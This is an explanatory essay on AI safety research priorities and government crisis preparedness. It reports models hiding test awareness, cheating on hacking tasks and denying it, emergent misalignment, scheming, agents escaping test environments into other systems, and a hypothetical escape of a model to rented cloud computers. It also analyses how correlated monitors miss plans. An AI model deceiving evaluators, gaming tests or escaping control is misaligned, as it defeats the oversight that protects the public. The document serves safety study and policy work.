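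The description doesn't have to be true, however. The two copies could develop a private code, or describe something false that happens to help with the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings by other means. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but hadn't written this down. In another trial, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with the tool did better than those without it.

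Anthropic's monitors now include tools of this kind, but Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main defence. They depend on weaker assumptions than the original programme did, since a translator can be useful without explaining the whole network.

The earlier work could still have been useful despite the change of priorities. DeepMind's team says its skills and tools transferred well to other problems. This is the team's view of its own work, but the study of emergent misalignment provides some independent support.

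### Tests that models recognise

Behavioural testers observe what a model does on a task and assume that it would do much the same in real use. AISI found that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better because of it, but its good behaviour is harder to interpret.

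In July 2026, AISI reported that all five of the leading models it had tested cheated on hacking tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, adds that most would not admit it when asked. A model might have cheated because it thought the task was artificial, but developers still learned of a fault they could investigate.

Tests also become outdated. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that tests of current models cannot show what the next generation will do. Apollo has made such testing its second priority and now concentrates on how changes in training affect behaviour. If it finds that a kind of training reliably produces deception, developers could apply that result to models that nobody has tested yet.

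### Flaws planted on purpose

Some researchers deliberately give a model a flaw, such as a hidden goal, and see whether others can find or remove it. They call the result a *model organism*, after the mice and flies that biologists study. Because they know what the flaw is, they can check whether the others got the right answer, which is rare in alignment research. But a detector that finds planted goals might miss one that arose naturally, because the two may look different inside the network.

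An important discovery from such work was accidental. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that they had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave people. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*. It disappeared when they changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class. The model seemed to have learned something broader than bad programming, perhaps a general picture of itself as harmful.

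No one had listed emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave more broadly, as a danger, and it surprised researchers. By June 2025, an OpenAI team had used an existing interpretability technique to find an internal pattern that was associated with the behaviour and resembled a villainous character. The team could strengthen or weaken the behaviour by adjusting that pattern, and it restored good behaviour by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples. The technique came from an ambitious research programme that interpretability teams later cut back.

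The discovery also changed how researchers think about reward hacking. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), that Anthropic published research in August 2026 which found that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A high cheating rate may therefore be a sign of other faults. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports the same concern about Gray Swan's results, although those results alone do not establish the link.

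Developers screen training data for harmful material, but screening can miss data that makes a model misbehave. They therefore also need methods for finding faults after training, and they can test those methods on model organisms.

### Methods that fail together

Every method relies on an assumption that could fail, so it makes sense to use several. This helps less if the methods fail in the same cases.

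Suppose a company has three monitors, each of which misses one dangerous plan in ten. If the misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same plan only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. But if all three read the model's written reasoning, and 8% of dangerous plans never appear there, all three will miss those plans. The company then misses at least 8% of dangerous plans, which is at least 80 times as many.

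Let s be the share of plans for which the shared assumption fails, m the share of the remaining plans that each monitor misses, and n the number of monitors. If misses among the remaining plans are unrelated, then

share missed by all = s + (1 − s)mⁿ

Adding monitors reduces only the second part, which is already close to zero in this example, so a fourth monitor that reads the same text would achieve almost nothing. Suppose the company instead adds a crude check on the model's actions that misses 40% of dangerous plans, whether or not the model wrote them down. The share missed would fall from about 8% to about 3.2% (8% × 40%), even though this check on its own is much worse than the other monitors.

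Methods that look different can share assumptions that are hard to spot. A model that recognises a test could adjust both its actions and its written reasoning, which could mislead both behavioural testing and anyone reading that reasoning. A monitor built from the same model as the agent it watches may miss the same problems. The tool that translates activations examines the network's internals, but both of its parts begin as copies of the model under study.

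A single cause can also produce a fault and hide it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that when developers reward the wrong thing, the model's written reasoning becomes less informative. The same mistake can teach a model to cheat, so monitors that read this reasoning may be least effective on the models that most need monitoring.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, draws on 25 expert interviews and a literature review. It identifies three properties that current oversight methods rely on: models reason in text, have a limited ability to game tests, and have internal activity that people can interpret. It also lists more than 20 ways oversight could get worse, several of which could combine. Developers might not notice the decline because they do not routinely track many of the relevant properties.

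Researchers can measure how much different methods' misses overlap by trying the methods on the same model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted flaws. Suppose two detectors each miss 20 of 200 flawed models. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about two of the same models. If both miss the same 15, the detectors are much more alike than they seem, and the researchers should examine what those 15 models have in common. This test covers only flaws that someone thought to plant, so the real overlap could be larger.

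The most dissimilar methods may be those that don't depend on understanding the model. Limiting an agent's internet access works whether its intentions are good, bad or unreadable, just as separating networks limits an intruder nobody has identified. The restriction can still fail if the agent finds a flaw in the barrier, as the OpenAI agents did in July, and it makes the agent less useful.

Funding a variety of methods also costs money. Interpretability research needs people with unusual skills and access to a model's internals, and ten projects with one researcher each may all be too small to succeed. A funder with a small budget might do better with two methods that rest on clearly different assumptions than with six it can barely support.

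### Does general safety work speed up AI?

Work that helps with many failure modes often improves AI products too, so it may bring dangerous systems closer. The clearest case is preference learning, which made models more helpful and less offensive but also made ChatGPT possible, and ChatGPT brought more money and competition into AI development. A fix for reward hacking could have a similar effect, because a company can sell more of an agent's work if customers don't have to check it for cheating.

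Christiano, who helped invent preference learning, argued in 2023 that its effect on the pace of AI had been small, because companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. That is plausible for a fairly simple method, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. If companies would have done the work anyway, safety researchers also added less by doing it first.

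A project's value depends on how much more it speeds up needed safety methods than dangerous AI capabilities. If it brings a safety method forward by six months and dangerous capabilities forward by one, people have five more months to use the method, but if it brings capabilities forward by eight months, they are worse off. Researchers can rarely estimate either effect well, but they can ask who would pay for the work if no safety funder did. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make agents reliable, but weaker ones to find out whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Outside money therefore probably makes more difference to research on that question, and success would do less to improve the product.

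Publishing safety work can also do harm. A published recipe for a model organism might help someone build a harmful model, and developers could train a model to pass a published test without making it any safer. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent such training. Researchers can often reduce these harms by sharing sensitive details with only a few other teams, though this makes their results harder to check.

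These objections are stronger against some kinds of general preparation than others. Better barriers around test environments, for example, help with many failure modes and do little to make a model more capable.

### The case for betting on one threat

Some researchers prefer to concentrate on one danger. Apollo Research works mainly on *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Apollo wants to know whether future models will have such aims by default and whether training against them will fail.

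Research aimed specifically at scheming is a reasonable bet because general methods may miss it. Ordinary testing finds faults that a model makes no effort to hide, but a scheming model would try to pass the tests. The research may also take years, and there might be little warning if the first clear case involves a very capable model.

Whether to fund research on one specific failure mode or on AI dangers in general depends partly on how much of the total expected harm that failure mode accounts for. Suppose a specific programme would prevent half of the expected harm from scheming and no other harm. For the same money, a general programme would prevent a tenth of the expected harm from all AI dangers. If scheming accounts for a share s of the total expected harm, the specific programme prevents 0.5s of the total and the general one prevents 0.1. The specific programme is better if s is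 more than 20%.

The choice also depends on how hard alignment will be, and people disagree about that. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judges most current models to be fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. The essay uses a graph by Chris Olah on which people can spread their expectations of the difficulty from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine and the Moon landings in between. If alignment is like building a steam engine, developers can mostly test models and fix faults as they appear. If it is much harder, those methods may stop working only when the models are too capable for anyone to correct, and research on scheming or even on ideal agents would be worth more.

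Research on one specific threat can also help with others, as research on MERS did with covid-19 vaccines. Methods for detecting a scheming model might also detect one that cheats or one that a criminal has tampered with. Apollo's work on how training shapes a model's aims would be useful if those aims turned out to be harmful in some unexpected way, but much less useful if the main danger came from people misusing obedient models.

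Individual researchers don't need to hedge the way a funder does. Someone who has spent five years studying deception will probably achieve more by continuing than by splitting their time among four subjects. A funder can support that person alongside others whose work rests on different assumptions. Without such a funder, many researchers may choose the same fashionable method, each for good reasons, and the field could come to depend on it without anyone intending that.

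## Building AI governance capacity before the crisis is known

If alignment research and company safeguards fail to prevent a dangerous incident, governments will have to respond. Officials can't know beforehand whether it will involve an escaped model, a biological weapon or something nobody has described, but in almost any case they would need to find out what was happening, put someone in charge and have the legal power to act. They can prepare for all three needs without predicting the incident.

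### Ranked threats and response capabilities

Governments often plan for emergencies by estimating how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do, then preparing first for the threats with the highest expected harm. This works if officials roughly know the likelihoods. Suppose a flood that kills 500 people happens about once in ten years, an average of 50 deaths a year. Suppose also that an AI disaster would kill 100,000 people, but one expert puts the yearly chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000. The average is 1,000 deaths a year on the first estimate and one on the second, so the AI disaster ranks far above the flood or far below it, depending on which expert officials believe.

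*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) reports that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with an assessed chance below 1 in 100,000 a year. Britain's risk register treats AI as a long-term pressure rather than a possible sudden emergency.

In *capability-based planning*, officials list the tasks responders would face in a varied set of scenarios, then look for response capabilities that many of the scenarios require. The US Department of Homeland Security did this with its 15 national scenarios. Britain's National Capabilities Assessment, which covered 23 response capabilities in 2026, works in a similar way. Neither country has a set of AI scenarios for this kind of planning.

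### An escaped model on rented computers

Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model copying itself from its developer's systems to rented cloud computers. Officials can work out what they would need if this happened today without knowing how likely it is.

If an AI model escaped to rented cloud computers, its developer might notice a very large transfer of data. The cloud company would see a new customer running heavy computations and paying its bills, like thousands of legitimate customers. The first warning would therefore probably come from the developer, so the government would need to require developers to report escapes and have an office that answers at any hour. An escaped model could rent more computers within minutes, but the FRONTIER Act, a bill proposed in the US Congress in July 2026, set the reporting deadline at 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

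One question to settle before a crisis is who would lead the response. In August 2026, five US senators asked the Trump administration which agencies and officials were responsible for judging the risks of AI models. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) names several candidates, including the Department of Commerce, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. The administration has since set up an AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence. Its public work so far has included agreeing deadlines with AI companies, a very different task from running an emergency response.

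*What legal powers would they need?* Officials would need the power to make the cloud company identify its customer, preserve its records and switch off the machines. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Representative Trahan, emergency orders under the July version of the FRONTIER Act would restrict a developer's own development, deployment or internal use of a model. On that wording, an order could stop the developer from running the model, but it is unclear whether it could make a cloud company shut down the escaped copy. If the machines were abroad, officials would also need another government's help.

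The same arrangements would help against someone who used rented machines to run a stolen model or carry out a cyberattack. They would be much less useful if senior officials were using AI to gain unchecked power, because those officials might control the response.

Parts of this scenario have already happened. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

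### The 2026 pilot

Mengesha and colleagues tried to turn this kind of exercise into a general method. They chose four classes of threat and, for each, three yes-or-no dimensions on which scenarios could differ:

| Threat class | First dimension | Second dimension | Third dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few people or organisations have the AI? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
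| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the user have authority to use the AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biological threats | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the user have authority to use the AI this way? | Do only a few people or organisations have the AI? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? | Do only a few people or organisations have the AI? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

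Each class should therefore have eight scenarios, one for each combination. Where several scenarios fit one combination, the team preferred the more severe ones. Four classes would give 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

The team also listed 65 response capabilities. Each pairs an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment or the computing power it uses. This is more precise than a general aim such as "respond to AI incidents".

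#### How the ratings work

The raters first decide what a capability would mean in a particular scenario. They then find the earliest moment at which it is needed, a well-meaning government would know and agree that it should use it, and the measure could reach its target. After that, they make five judgements:

1. *Applicable:* does the scenario create a need for this capability? If not, they stop.
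2. *Effectiveness:* how much would it help, from 1 (hardly at all) to 3 (it changes the course of the crisis)?
3. *Necessary:* would the response fail without it?
4. *Externalities:* how much harm would the measure itself do, from 1 (it costs only money and effort) to 3 (severe harm)?
5. *Deployable:* could a competent government improvise it in time?

Raters write down their reasons before they give scores. They score effectiveness and harm separately because a measure can rank high on both. For example, shutting down a whole data centre might stop an escaped model but could also cut off a hospital that used the same machines.

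#### Five ways to set priorities

Governments want different things from their preparations, so the team applied five decision rules to the same ratings. A capability's score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

| Rule | What the capability must do to pass |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe harm |
| Decisive only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe harm |
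| Do no harm | Help at least partly, at a cost of only money and effort |
| No substitute | Help at least partly, and be something the response would fail without |
| Worst case | Meet the "no substitute" test in a scenario that threatens humanity's survival |

"No-regret" is looser here than in climate planning, because a capability can come first under this rule and still be useless in some scenarios.

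#### What the pilot found

Institutional mobilisation (getting the responsible public bodies to act) and joint international action ranked highest under nearly every counting rule. When only decisive measures counted, containing a model's deployment came first, at 32% of scenarios, and institutional mobilisation fell to 4%. So the raters thought coordination would help in many crises but would seldom be enough to end one.

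Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government can act before it has settled its attitude to risk if most rules give similar rankings. This finding is weaker than it seems, because four of the five rules allow a measure that helps only partly, and the one rule with a higher standard of effectiveness changed the order.

Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated, with no substitute for any of them. Such a response is fragile, because if each capability had an independent 90% chance of being ready, all 12 would be ready only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Biological scenarios required few of the capabilities. One scenario about a race to build very advanced AI required none, so either the list lacks the right capability or emergency response can't solve that problem.

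The team also compared how often a capability was needed with how often a government could improvise it. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. Governments already have health and cybersecurity agencies, which probably explains much of the difference.

These results are preliminary. The team did its own rating and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The best preparation could be among the 52 that nobody rated, and one rater who was quick to call things "necessary" could have produced the figure of 12 out of 13. A full exercise with 28 scenarios would cover 1,820 capability-scenario pairs, each requiring up to five judgements.

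The choice of scenarios also affects the results because the team weighted them all equally. The method measures what governments need but doesn't show what any government already has or when to pay for each capability.

The team's main practical advice, which depends little on the exact scores, is that governments name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check their working relationships with AI companies, suppliers and allies. Both steps are fairly cheap. The team cites research by Chatham House, a British institute, which found that officials built such relationships during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and covid-19, although they needed them beforehand.

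### If-then commitments and disputed thresholds

An if-then commitment lets people agree on what to do without agreeing on when they will have to do it. For example, a company might promise that if tests show a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has added certain protections. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published policies with such triggers.

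*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that certain incidents or signs of misuse in public bodies should automatically lead to closer human oversight, an independent review or suspension of the AI system. Such rules should stay usable whether AI progress slows, continues or speeds up. Nobody has tested this framework in practice.

The weak point of if-then commitments is the condition that triggers them, because people may disagree about where the threshold should be or whether a model has crossed it. Mengesha and colleagues report that companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders have no reliable way to check them. Companies have also withdrawn or loosened some of their commitments.

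Even the basic terms are in dispute. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found large differences between official definitions of loss of control. Under one international statement, it occurs only when people have "no clear path to regaining control". Under a bill introduced in the US Senate, it would include any system operating beyond the scope its designers intended. The OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably meet the second definition but not the first. A government and a company could therefore both promise to act on loss of control and then disagree about whether it had happened.

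Stix and colleagues suggest separating three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* is fairly easy to contain, *bounded* loss of control does great damage but people can still contain it, and *strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. A government could plan a different response for each degree, and so begin investigating a deviation while experts still disagreed about whether something worse was under way.

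Uncertainty about a threshold can also discourage people from paying for precautions. Suppose ten companies can each spend £1 million on a shared precaution, and a disaster would cost each of them £5 million. If they all know that preventing it takes ten contributions, a company that expects the others to pay should pay too, because holding back would save it £1 million but cost it £5 million.

Now suppose the number needed could be anything from one to ten, with each number equally likely. Each contribution reduces the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth only £0.5 million to the company that makes it. Every company does better by not contributing, even though each contribution would be worth £5 million to the ten of them together. The precaution now needs fewer contributions on average, yet cooperation fails. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate negotiations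 in which cooperation collapsed this way when players did not know the threshold.

### A registry of response plans

Mengesha proposes a *Scenario Response Registry* to help organisations coordinate before a crisis. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and a public authority would run the registry. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then compare the plans.

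In the case of the escaped model, the developer might promise to alert an agency within an hour, and the cloud company might promise to switch off the machines once that agency ordered it to. But the agency might have written in its own plan that it had no power to give that order. Each plan could look sensible on its own, and only someone who read all three would notice that nobody would switch off the machines.

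The scenarios could be public, but the plans would have restricted access because they might reveal weaknesses. Other fields have comparable arrangements. The International Health Regulations, for example, require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time.

Mengesha argues that companies invest too little in this kind of coordination because each pays the full cost of its own preparations while everyone shares the benefits. Companies may also prefer to keep their plans vague, since a clear promise limits what they can do later. Both incentives are plausible, but they explain underfunding better than they explain why a government has not named a lead agency, since naming one costs very little. Rivalry between departments may explain that better.

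Filing plans would not remove these incentives. In the ten-company example, a company would still save £0.5 million by holding back if the other nine paid. Mengesha therefore suggests rewards for good plans, such as government contracts or access to public computers, and bonds that companies would lose if they failed to act. A bond of more than £0.5 million would make paying the better choice for each company. But someone would have to decide whether a company had broken its promise, which brings back the dispute over thresholds.

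Nobody has built such a registry, so there is no evidence yet on whether companies would file honest plans or follow them in an emergency.

### How far the measures of 2026 depend on a named threat

Several measures from 2026 could help with dangers that nobody has foreseen, but some are much better suited to this than others. The table begins with those that depend least on identifying the threat in advance.

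| Measure | What someone has to specify in advance | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators inside companies | Very little, if they may investigate anything unusual | Proposed in a draft US bill |
| Shared alerts under the Paris Call | What counts as a serious incident | Voluntary |
| Incident reporting | Which events companies must report | Law in California; laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027 |
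| Outside audits under the White House Accord | Which controls the auditor checks | Voluntary |
| Outside audits in Illinois | Which catastrophic risks the company's plan must cover | Compulsory from January 2028 |
| New federal powers to block a model | Which danger justifies an order | Proposed in three US bills |

#### Reports and alerts

California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to report incidents. How much these laws cover depends on how they define an incident. The July version of the FRONTIER Act listed four kinds: theft of a model or unauthorised access to it, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases the danger. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four require no harm, so companies would have to report some near misses.

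The bill defined catastrophic risk more narrowly. A single incident had to cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to have helped with a weapon, committed an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The definition would not cover a government that used AI to entrench itself, unless one of these things also happened. It also would not cover harm that built up slowly over many small incidents.

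Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents through an international system and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

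#### Audits

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, six American companies agreed to four layers of checks: controls on their models, an internal team to test the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of board members. The controls must cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and must stop models from entering systems in unintended ways. The last requirement is fairly general because it applies whatever leads a model to do so.

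The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by December 31 and set minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The promises remain voluntary, and the companies have no deadline for completing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). President Trump called the accord morally binding.

Illinois has gone further, becoming the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement begins on January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor will check whether a company has followed its own safety plan. If the plan omits a danger, the company could pass its audit and still be unprepared for that danger.

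#### The bills in Congress

Three main bills would create a new regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to assess models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
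- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, set binding standards and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do. It would also let the regulator limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

Approval before release would come too late to catch the escaped model, because the developer had not tried to release it. The evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would have a chance to find the problem, because they would test models before companies used them internally. They would also be better placed than an outside auditor to notice a danger that nobody had listed.

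None of the three is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Emergency powers and their abuse

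Officials who can use a power against any danger can also use it for other purposes. For example, on June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an executive order stating that it did not authorise compulsory licences for AI models.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this made the government's review of new models voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and it received approval for a general release in July. The Center, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the administration was also fighting Anthropic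 in court and had not published its rules for judging models, so outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting the public or punishing Anthropic.

Members of both parties shared some of these concerns. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) describes a letter in which they asked the department for its legal authority, technical evidence and criteria. The Center also warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

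Refusing to pass a new law would not solve this problem, since the government acted under powers it already had. Congress could instead write a narrower power and close off the older route. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done this in several ways:

- The Commerce Secretary would have to state the danger and the conditions for lifting the order.
- A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a new finding.
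- The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and then go to court.
- Congress would receive a copy of every order.
- No federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk in any other way.

These limits are useful but leave gaps. A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days before the government needed a new finding, long enough to seriously damage a company. Officials could also try to avoid the last limit by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

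Stricter limits on the government's power to block AI models can make a real emergency harder to handle. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. If a model had escaped, even a day's delay in court could matter. A short blocking order that a judge reviews soon after it takes effect seems a better compromise, provided that it expires automatically.

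Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the measures providing evaluators are among those delayed, the government could stop models long before it had the staff to judge which ones to stop.

### Rules that favour the largest companies

Large companies can afford rules that would cripple a small competitor. If complying costs £2 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns £10 billion, but 4% for one that earns £50 million. Established companies also have more influence over how the rules are worded. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) recounts that New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, which was dropped from the law after months of negotiation with heavy industry involvement. Hashim likewise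 thinks Anthropic's draft bill puts the company's business interests ahead of safety.

Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting smaller companies. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the heaviest duties applied only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A middle tier began at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending.

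Revenue is a poor measure of danger. Under a revenue test, a new company with rich investors could spend $5 billion on a very capable model before selling anything and face only the lightest duties. A test based on spending or AI capabilities would cover that company and still exempt genuinely small ones.

The largest companies also disagree about regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, while other technology companies lobbied hard against it. A company may support a rule out of self-interest because it already follows it, but the disagreement makes it harder to believe that these laws simply favour the industry. The objection is stronger against the MONITOR Act, because a new company with one product could fail while waiting for a licence.

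### Capacity in place of concrete safeguards

A government can call itself prepared because it has a task force, principles and a list of contacts, even if none of these could stop anything. In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government. In its letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition argues that voluntary transparency will keep falling short without such standards.

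The pilot partly supports this objection, since institutional mobilisation ranked near the top under most rules but was decisive in only 4% of scenarios. The same objection can be made to the White House Accord, because a company could hire an auditor by the deadline without making its models safer.

Planners can guard against this by describing each capability precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether it exists. For example, an outsider could check whether a government can get a named cloud company to switch off a customer's machines within two hours, at night, without a new law. "Coordinate with cloud companies" is too vague to check.

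Officials can build general capacity alongside specific safeguards. Mengesha, who argues for more spending on coordination, still considers prevention the better investment against dangers that threaten humanity's survival. When officials already understand a danger, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons, they have little reason to wait for a more general solution.

However, detailed rules can go out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That speed is a good reason to let a regulator update the standards, but standards are still needed, because a published safety plan protects nobody if the company has set itself an easy target.

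Binding rules also need people to enforce them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill gave the main responsibilities to a new under secretary of commerce but did not mention CAISI, the department's existing AI testing centre. The under secretary could have received a report of an escaped model with no technical team to investigate it.

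## Deciding what to do now and what to leave until later

No government can pay for every preparation at once, so it has to decide which ones to begin now. It has to recruit engineers before it receives a report of an escaped model if it expects them to investigate, but it could probably still draft a ban on a new kind of misuse after seeing how the misuse works.

As a basic rule, work that takes longer than the warning time has to start before anyone recognises the problem. Other work can wait, and should wait if people are likely to learn something that would change it.

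### Two AI preparations

Suppose a government expects six months to pass between the first clear sign of a dangerous AI capability and serious harm. It is considering setting up a corps of 100 evaluators to test AI models and making a rule against one kind of misuse, such as using AI agents to break into waterworks. The figures are invented.

| | Corps of evaluators | Misuse rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 6 months to create the posts, 12 to recruit, 18 to train | 1 month to draft, 2 to consult, 1 to bring into force |
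| Lead time | 36 months | 4 months |
| Result of starting at the first sign | Ready 30 months late | Ready 2 months early |
| What officials would learn by waiting | Little, because evaluators need similar skills for many dangers | A lot, because they would see how attackers use the models |

The government should start hiring evaluators now. It can leave the rule until later if ministers already have the legal power to make it, because the rule then takes only four months. If parliament first needs 18 months to pass a law granting that power, the lead time is 22 months, so the government should seek the power now and leave the rule's details open. Many specific preparations have a slow, general part that people can do early.

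The six months is also a guess, and it depends on how fast AI improves. If models began to improve twice as fast, they would get from the first worrying test result to serious harm in about three months, and the rule would be a month late.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set out the main considerations in a 2014 essay on when to work on dangers to humanity's survival. The case for waiting is that people see the distant future less clearly than the near future. Someone who spends ten years on one way of making AI safe may find that the approach was irrelevant, that companies would have done the work anyway, or that later tools make the work easy. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. MIRI's theory of ideal agents is an example of the risk of starting early.

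Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. A field should change direction early because the longer it trains the wrong specialists, the more effort it wastes. Building skills and institutions early also helps because they grow. If experienced evaluators can double their number every 18 months, ten become 40 in three years, so a country that starts three years earlier has four times as many on any given date. Ord warns that growing too fast can change a group's values or cause it to collapse.

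Some work also has to happen in order. Builders cannot start the tenth floor of a tower before the ninth, however many workers they hire. Ord was least sure of this argument for starting early, because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most. It applies well to the evaluators, who cannot train until someone recruits them.

Finally, some choices become fixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the last major treaty on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Governments are now negotiating over space and autonomous weapons, and the precedents they set could still apply when AI is far more powerful.

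Ord concluded that people should begin by building general resources, such as money, skills and political influence, and leave most specific research until later. At the time, the median expert in one survey gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. That estimate left decades for general resources to grow, but the danger could still come much sooner.

### Why early dangers deserve extra weight

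*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares two scenarios, one where AI arrives "soon", within 20 years, and one where it arrives "later", in the 50 years after that. Most people thought later was much more likely. But if AI came soon, fewer people would have worked on making it safe, so each person's contribution would count for more.

The argument depends on diminishing returns. When nobody knows even roughly how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt expects the chance of solving it to rise by about the same amount each time the total work doubles. If each doubling adds 5 percentage points, going from 10 to 20 researcher-years adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Each extra researcher-year adds about 0.5 points in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

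His first model compares the value of a little extra work on the two problems:

value of soon-work ÷ value of later-work = (pₛ ÷ pₗ) × (nₛ ÷ nₗ) × (rₗ ÷ rₛ)

Here p is the probability of facing each problem, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work people will have done before they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues to estimate each ratio, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying them gives 3.3, so extra work on the early danger was about three times as valuable, even though his colleagues thought that danger was less than a quarter as likely.

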